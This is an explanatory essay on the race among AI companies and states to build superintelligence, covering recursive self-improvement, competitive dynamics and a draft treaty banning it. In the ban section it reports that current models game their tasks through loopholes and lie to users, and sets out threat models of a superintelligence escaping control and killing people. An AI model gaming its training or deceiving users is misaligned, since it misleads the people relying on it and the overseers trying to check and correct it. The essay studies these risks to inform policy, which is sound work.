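# Can international policy stop or slow the race to superintelligence?

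## What the race to superintelligence is and who is in it

The race to superintelligence is the competition among technology companies, and among the countries where they operate, to build artificial intelligence that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The leading competitors are American and Chinese. By December 2026 none had built such a system, though the heads of several companies had begun to warn that it was near, and some had called for a slower pace.

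Superintelligence usually means a still hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities in all areas, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and a system could surpass humans in mathematics or programming well before it does in law or management.

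### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

"Super Intelligence" is also the US government's official term for artificial intelligence in general. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order takes its definition unchanged from an existing statute. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, including ordinary spam filters.

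The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the immediate change is one of terminology, and that statutes keep their wording and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Usage has stayed uneven in the meantime. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the older, higher bar.

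The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by claiming that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. Under the order's definition, this refers to AI in general, not specifically to a project to build machines beyond human ability. The programmes on the same page fit that reading: faster permits for data centers, exports of American chips and models, and AI lessons in schools. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September, the White House said the two had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A future US–China text on "super intelligence" might cover all of AI or only its most extreme form, and readers would have to check its definitions to know which.

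### Who is competing, and where they stand

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. Five American companies compete at or near that level: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI. The best-known Chinese laboratories are DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

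One common measure of AI capability is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Which model leads depends largely on what the test measures. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) showed that when OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index, it led Anthropic's best model 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by three points in software engineering. A newer benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) rates that model poorly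 at software engineering and calls Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement that is still overrated.

None of these scores shows that a model can do a person's job. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

The Chinese laboratories were close behind and gaining. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By then, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had reached first place in a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming work over many steps. In October, the state-owned China Daily reported a gap of around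 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because a small difference in average score can hide a large one on the hardest tasks, and the two figures may not use the same measure. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. This comparison covers only publicly available models, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released.

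### Two contests at once

The companies compete with one another for customers, investors, researchers and the prestige of having the best model. They would be rivals even if China had no AI industry. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. None of the companies wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't exploit it.

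The contest between states has other stakes: military power, economic weight and influence over technical standards. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order Trump issued that December, describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and treats American companies as the means of winning it.

The race between companies and the race between the United States and China intensify each other, but they call for different remedies. Congress could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with a single statute, and none of them would then have to fear that the others would cheat. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so they would need an agreement and a way to verify compliance. A remedy for one race can also leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Strict domestic limits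 might cause American companies to lose ground to Chinese ones, and a treaty would achieve little unless each government controlled its own developers.

### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the urgency on all sides comes from the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research faster.

The process would begin with AI assisting human researchers. Researchers at a frontier developer think of a change to a model, write code to try it, run the experiment, read the results and decide what to try next. AI already does much of the coding, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to rapidly rising spending on AI coding inside OpenAI. At this stage people still choose the experiments, so their judgment and working hours limit the pace.

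In the next stage a model handles the whole cycle as well as a good human researcher. The developer can then run many copies of it day and night, which no company can do with its staff. The copies produce a better model, which takes over the research, and the cycle repeats with less and less for people to do.

Whether this leads to an explosion of progress or a modest speed-up depends on two quantities. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months, each generation makes research *s* times faster than the last, and each further improvement takes *d* times as much work. Each generation then takes *d/s* times as long as the one before. If research speed doubles every time and the work gets no harder, the generations take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 24 months. If the work also doubles each time, every generation takes 12 months. If difficulty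 grows faster than speed, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. These numbers are only an illustration, but much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about whether *s* will stay above *d*, and for how long.

Limited compute is one reason that automating AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure the total used in training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. An AI system doing research may think a thousand times faster than a person, but it must still wait for experiments to finish on the available chips, and new chips and power stations take years to build.

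If the process does take off, timing matters far more than in most technological competition. A developer whose research runs at four times the old speed does a year's work in three months, so a three-month lead can widen before a rival reaches the same stage. This gives each competitor a reason to hurry, although it is disputed whether such a lead would be decisive. It also gives outsiders less time to respond. A two-month safety test is a reasonable precaution when new generations arrive every year, but close to useless when they arrive every six weeks. Governments would probably have to put any limits on the process in place before it starts.

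Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations piece that if models are more capable than the people who design and train them, those people have by definition lost control of them. That doesn't follow, since people sometimes direct others who are more able than they are. But the worry is no longer confined to outsiders. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

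### How soon

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the developers keep racing and people lose control of the systems. In the other, the leading American project slows down long enough to make its AI safer.

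A course this fast requires *s* to stay well above *d* for several generations in a row. A detailed scenario is useful for planning because it can show what would follow if that happened, but it is not evidence that it will happen.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a different view in the same month, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades. They argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of these effects more than AI's capability will. Hong's finding that the highest-scoring models failed at ordinary office work fits this view well.

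The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. One is mainly about what AI will be able to do inside a laboratory, and the other is about how quickly the rest of society will change because of it. A hospital may need a decade to reorganize around a new tool, while an AI company can hand its own research to its models in weeks. Much of that research is also easy to check, because a training run produces a score. Slow institutions therefore provide real protection against harms that come from wide adoption, such as job losses, but much less against a dangerous system that stays inside the company that trained it. How much time governments have depends on which of these dangers they are trying to prevent.

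### Four aims

People who want governments to act on the race may want very different things. Some want to stop it, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who called on Congress in the first week of December 2026 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In this debate, a ban would prohibit building superintelligence, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met, and it need not affect the AI that people already use.

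Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in an essay in September 2026, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. Martin traces the preference for pacing over pausing to a fatalism in the industry, a belief that someone will invent the technology sooner or later. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to get the safeguards right first.

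The US government's declared aim is to stay ahead. This doesn't require anyone to slow down, although some supporters hope that a long enough lead would let the leader be more cautious. Deterrence means making a rival afraid to push ahead. A state might threaten sanctions, sabotage or worse if another came close to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. Deterrence requires a credible threat and a way of knowing what the rival is doing, but not the rival's agreement.

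People confuse these aims partly because one measure can serve several of them. Restricting chip exports to China slows Chinese developers, which helps the United States stay ahead, but it slows progress on the world's most advanced models only if American companies slow down too. Someone who supports the restriction for safety may vote for years with someone who wants the United States to win the race, and the two may disagree only when China offers to negotiate.

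The choice among these aims depends on what caused the race and what could end it. The race may have come from a few identifiable decisions, or from the separate choices of many companies, investors and governments, none of which chose the race as a whole. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because two governments might still agree to end a race that nobody planned, and a race that began with one decision might no longer be stoppable by any single decision.

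## The case that the race is the sum of many separate decisions

Several writers explain the race to superintelligence as an aggregate outcome, a result that many actors produce through separate choices, though none of them chose it as a whole. Drivers trying to get home create a traffic jam in this way, though none of them wants one. Some of these writers doubt that anyone can stop the race.

### How separate choices add up

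The argument starts from each actor's incentives. Companies want customers, investors want a return, and governments want security and growth. When each acts on these wants, it raises the pressure on the others. A company that releases a better model takes business from its rivals, and a government that spends heavily on AI alarms other governments. The result is a race that none of the participants adopted as policy and that runs faster and less carefully than they would like.

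*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gave an early and influential version of this argument. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last person who could have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for situations in which, even if one actor changed course, "the level of risk would basically be left unchanged". They compare such a situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

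They illustrate this with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

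In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) described a more general mechanism, the multipolar trap. It arises when competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they all value. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the others must copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone is in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander named the process after Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains that nobody is supposed to believe in Moloch, and that treating the system as a person emphasizes how unlike a person it is.

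An AI developer might sacrifice two months of safety testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, and that much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither sell nor buy it. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected companies to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable, and saw precedents in the car and chemical industries. None of this requires bad intentions, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the same point about companies that resist regulation to protect future profits and states that compete for strategic benefits.

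The effect of one developer's restraint depends on which rivals the others respond to. Suppose that five developers would each work at a pace of 1 without competitors, and that each adds half the pace of its fastest rival. All five settle at a pace of 2. If one stops, the other four continue at 2, because each still has a rival working at that pace. If they instead responded to the average pace of their rivals, counting the stopped developer as zero, they would slow to 1.6. If all five ignored one another, they would still work at 1, half their original pace.

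The numbers are invented, but the question is real. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the first version, in which competitors look at whoever is ahead. But the experiment used paired volunteers playing a game, and companies with lawyers, customers and reputations may behave differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety. Buyers often pay for reliability, and liability can make carelessness expensive.

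### Laboratories founded in response to other laboratories

The history of the leading American companies fits the argument well. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. It therefore seemed good, he wrote in the email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

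Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that Musk feared what would happen if DeepMind won, and wrote of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit. An email that OpenAI later published shows Altman planning bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. DeepMind was preparing what Altman called "massive counteroffers" to keep OpenAI from hiring the people it needed to get started.

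The founders soon also distrusted one another. In a 2017 message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. They objected to a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk left the following year and founded xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and other former OpenAI executives started Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated mission. Sutskever also left, and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

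Each of these founders had a reason to think that the existing leaders were the wrong people to build the technology, but each new laboratory gave those leaders another rival. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could produce "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", yet in 2025 The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* described him as a staunch proponent of winning that race.

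Anthropic then loosened its own rules under the same pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026. It argued in the new policy that if one careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in.

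This is close to a textbook multipolar trap, described by a participant. It is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to continue anyway. Anthropic has at least stated what would change its mind. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company supported a pause on condition that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stopped on the same terms. Critics pointed out that the company had filed for a stock-market listing a week earlier, and that Trump's adviser David Sacks had previously accused it of using safety rules to hold back competitors.

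### Investors and suppliers

The potential revenue from AGI is large enough to attract capital whatever the risks. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and critic of the race, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one, whereas ordinary software only makes them more productive. Wages are a substantial share of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year, so capturing even a small part of them would bring in trillions of dollars annually.

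Accepting the money creates new obligations, as Anthropic's share prospectus shows. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the November filing that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and commitments to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term compute, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million.

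Anthropic has committed to spend much more on compute than its customers have committed to pay it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if those customers leave. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." In those six months, it spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving existing customers.

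A company in this position has to keep selling, which is hard once rivals have overtaken its model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its competitors without it. Anthropic would host independent evaluators unilaterally, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

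OpenAI's finances have the same effect. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors. The wider economy has a stake too. The Council on Foreign Relations piece cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings will reach as much as 2.5 percent of US output in 2027, and notes that AI stocks fell after the company leaders called for a slower pace in September.

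### Governments and armed forces

The US government openly supports the race. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends more than 90 federal measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure, and lead abroad. The same day, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centers and told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for them, which could include loans, grants, and tax incentives. More than thirty states also offer tax breaks for data centers. The governors who sign these tax breaks want construction jobs and a larger tax base, and probably give little thought to superintelligence.

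China has used industrial policy for longer. In 2017 its State Council, the national cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. A month after the American plan, the State Council launched the "AI Plus" initiative, which mainly promotes adoption. It aims to bring AI into research, industry, consumer goods and public services, with AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 percent of the economy and society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Local governments subsidize computing for small firms, and the state put 344 billion yuan into the third round of its chip investment fund in 2024.

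These policies can speed up the development of superintelligence even if neither government wants it, because a data center built to run factory software can also train a frontier model. A race can also start without either government wanting one. The Cairo Review essay calls the US–China contest a self-fulfilling prophecy: American officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, and tried to slow China down with export controls, which gave China more reason to build its own chips.

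Military demand adds another motive, which often depends on what rivals do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage. If planners in Beijing reason the same way, a rumor about the other side may be enough for either country to start pursuing them.

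The armed forces are also a customer of the AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and within a day OpenAI announced its own agreement, so Anthropic's refusal did little to reduce the supply of AI to the military. The dispute also led to a federal court fight, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists among the unusual features of the company's IPO.

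### Removing one driver at a time

If the race is the sum of many separate decisions, it should continue even if any single cause were removed. No experiment can test this, but the evidence supports a reasonable guess about each cause.

Suppose first that China had no AI industry. The companies would probably still race each other, because Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to counter Google and didn't mention China in the reasons they gave each other. But the best political argument against domestic limits would disappear, along with much of the case for federal help.

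Removing venture capital and the stock market would slow the race much more. OpenAI could not have covered its 2025 costs from revenue, and Anthropic could hardly have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars. Google and Meta would still have their advertising profits, and Chinese laboratories would still have state support. But even Google seeks outside money to expand, and in June it planned to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Without this finance, the race would have fewer entrants and smaller training runs, and might take many years longer.

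Removing military demand would have the smallest effect, at least commercially. A $200 million contract is about 1 percent of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter, and the company kept growing through its dispute with the Pentagon. Fear of a rival's military power matters more than military purchases because it helps explain why governments want a national lead. But removing that fear would also remove much of the rivalry with China, so the two drivers are not really separate.

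The aggregate account is right that the reasons for racing are many and scattered, since some kind of race could continue if any one of the commercial, military or national motives disappeared. But this thought experiment removes only motives, and developers also need the means to race, which few actors control. If advanced chips became scarce, developers would all slow down, whatever their motives.

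### How few people decide

This concentration is the main evidence against the view that the race is the sum of many separate decisions. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Four suppliers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, account for at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments, by Herrera and Kahn's count. Two of the four, Alphabet and SpaceXAI, also build frontier models, so they are supplying a competitor, and the companies' decisions are not fully separate.

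Control within the companies also rests with a few people. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and the company has $131 billion in cash. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the founders to race, although the company's bills and competition from rivals might. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing, which suggests that he also has some room to choose. The 2017 dispute over who would run OpenAI was partly about what Brockman and Sutskever called "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", in an email quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

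Single decisions have also changed the course of the race. Google had kept its conversational models from the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About ten weeks later, Google announced a competing chatbot. A leader's choices have an especially large effect. If one of the five developers in the earlier arithmetic has its own pace of 2 instead of 1, the others work at about 2.7 while it competes and slow to 2 once it stops.

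Some of the participants are deliberately trying to build superintelligence. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was starting to aim for it. Meta named its main AI group Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence in September. The race is also, to some extent, US policy, since the government put the word "race" in the title of its AI plan. But nobody seems to have chosen the combination of so many competitors, such speed and so little time for safety work.

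There are moral reasons to be careful about explaining the race as the sum of many separate decisions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed in a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. James O'Sullivan goes further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), treating inevitability as a story spread by people who are building the technology and who present themselves as the only ones able to make it safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others, lists among the causes profit, national security, and self-deception by developers, who are inclined to see themselves as doing good.

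The two accounts can both be true. A prisoner's dilemma needs only two people, so a dozen executives can be caught in one. Their small number undermines the claim that responsibility is spread among too many people to assign to anyone. But it doesn't show that any one of them could end the race by leaving, and Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggests that they couldn't.

### Whether an unplanned race can be stopped

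Fatalists argue that because nobody chose the race, no policy can stop it. Altman reasoned similarly in his 2015 email, but added that because nobody could stop AI, he should help to build it. If enough people act on this reasoning, AI will look impossible to stop.

The inference fails because it confuses one actor's decision with a joint one. In the five-developer example, one company stopping alone would change nothing, but an agreement among all five to work at half speed would halve the pace of the race. The agreement could work even if nobody had planned the original speed, just as city governments use congestion charges to reduce traffic jams that no driver planned.

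But a city has a government, and the world doesn't. The software engineer Sean Goedecke concludes from Alexander's essay that the only long-run way out of a multipolar trap is for one power to rule, since a ruler can force everyone to cooperate. But Alexander's own list of things that limit such traps includes coordination, although he expected technological change to weaken it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which rival states concluded without a common ruler. The missile treaty lasted thirty years before the United States withdrew, so such agreements can end.

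People who believe in the race dynamic also generally don't accept the fatalist conclusion. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, starts from the premise that companies are racing to build AI smarter than humans in every way, but proposes that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040.

The aggregate account does support the narrower conclusion that appeals to one company's conscience will achieve little unless its rivals face the same limit at about the same time. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, a common limit requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to set the limit, technical means of monitoring compliance, and credible punishment for violations. At present, even people with influence tend to leave this work to others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favor a ban, write in *Won't the situation get better once governments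 get more involved?* that policymakers in Washington assume the companies have their AI under control, while people in the companies expect regulation to fix the problem.

A common limit would also have to apply to laboratories that don't exist yet. Distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust within OpenAI helped lead to the founding of Anthropic, so a rule that named only today's leaders would encourage dissatisfied founders to start new laboratories outside it. Rules on chips, data centers or large training runs would also cover newcomers, who need all three as much as Google does.

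Spending commitments are another obstacle to a slowdown. Anthropic's cash and credit of $146.6 billion would cover about a sixth of what it has promised to spend. A sudden limit on new models could leave it unable to pay its suppliers, and leave those suppliers with data centers built for growth that didn't happen. Governments that want a slowdown would have to decide who bears those losses, or expect the companies, their suppliers and their shareholders to fight the limit together.

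## The case for an international ban on building superintelligence

A worldwide ban on building superintelligence is the strictest shared limit under discussion. Its supporters argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that a dangerous one would threaten every country, whoever built it. On this view, a treaty would only require each government to do what is already in its own interest.

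### Why supporters expect disaster

The best-known version of the argument appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction.

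Supporters of a ban start their argument with how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it fails they can look for the faulty line. A large AI model comes out of an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody writes goals into those numbers or can reliably read goals out of them. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand about 3 percent of what happens inside AI models. Miotti heads ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban.

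Training rewards good scores, and a model can earn them in ways its developers never wanted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. The four researchers, who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that a superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Developers usually correct a model after seeing it fail, but they might not survive a failure of this kind.

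A country that built a superintelligence would be in as much danger as its rivals. A government decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, but a superintelligence, as Miotti describes it, would pursue its own objectives without human control. Miotti concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building one.

The evidence is much stronger for the beginning of this argument than for the end, because researchers have often caught models cheating, while extinction is a prediction about systems that don't exist. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent risk is enough to justify a ban, since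 governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

A government's incentive to cheat on a ban depends on which estimate of the risk it believes. If building a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, no government gains by cheating. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might take the gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The usual expert estimate, a 10 percent risk, is much closer to that gamble than to certain death, so a government that accepted it might support a ban and still be tempted to break it.

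### The 2025 statement

The idea reached a wider public through the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Bloomberg Law covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it.

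*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026, the number of signatories had reached 71,390.

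People this different could agree partly because the text leaves so much open. It sets no technical limit and doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or what would happen to a country that refused. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of respondents said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Five percent supported the current, unregulated course. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that would count undecided respondents as opponents. The 64 percent figure is the better measure of support for a conditional ban.

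### The draft treaty, article by article

The following month, Scher and colleagues set out a fifteen-article draft treaty for such a prohibition. They describe the numbers in it as best guesses that need further study.

Article I commits each member not to develop, deploy or seek artificial superintelligence (ASI), and to stop everyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Members must also give up activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. Article II defines ASI as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test a system for that ability, so the article also treats any unauthorized training above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build ASI.

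Article III creates the treaty body. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, makes the main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general does the daily work. In an emergency the director-general can change the limits alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Article IV limits training according to the amount of compute:

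| Type and amount of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling would rule out even new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better methods keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of compute. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download and no government could recall. The separate cap on further training is meant to stop developers from making those models much stronger. The technical body could grant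 exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medicine and safety testing.

Under Articles V to VII, members would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. They would also have to register each cluster's location and the type and number of its chips, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. An unregistered cluster at the 16-chip limit would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

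Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories and halts production wherever monitoring isn't possible. Article VII puts inspectors, cameras and power meters in the declared data centers. If the technical body can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off.

Compute is only one source of progress, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which work to supervise and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Under Article IX, each member would have an agency to enforce these rules, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors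 in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

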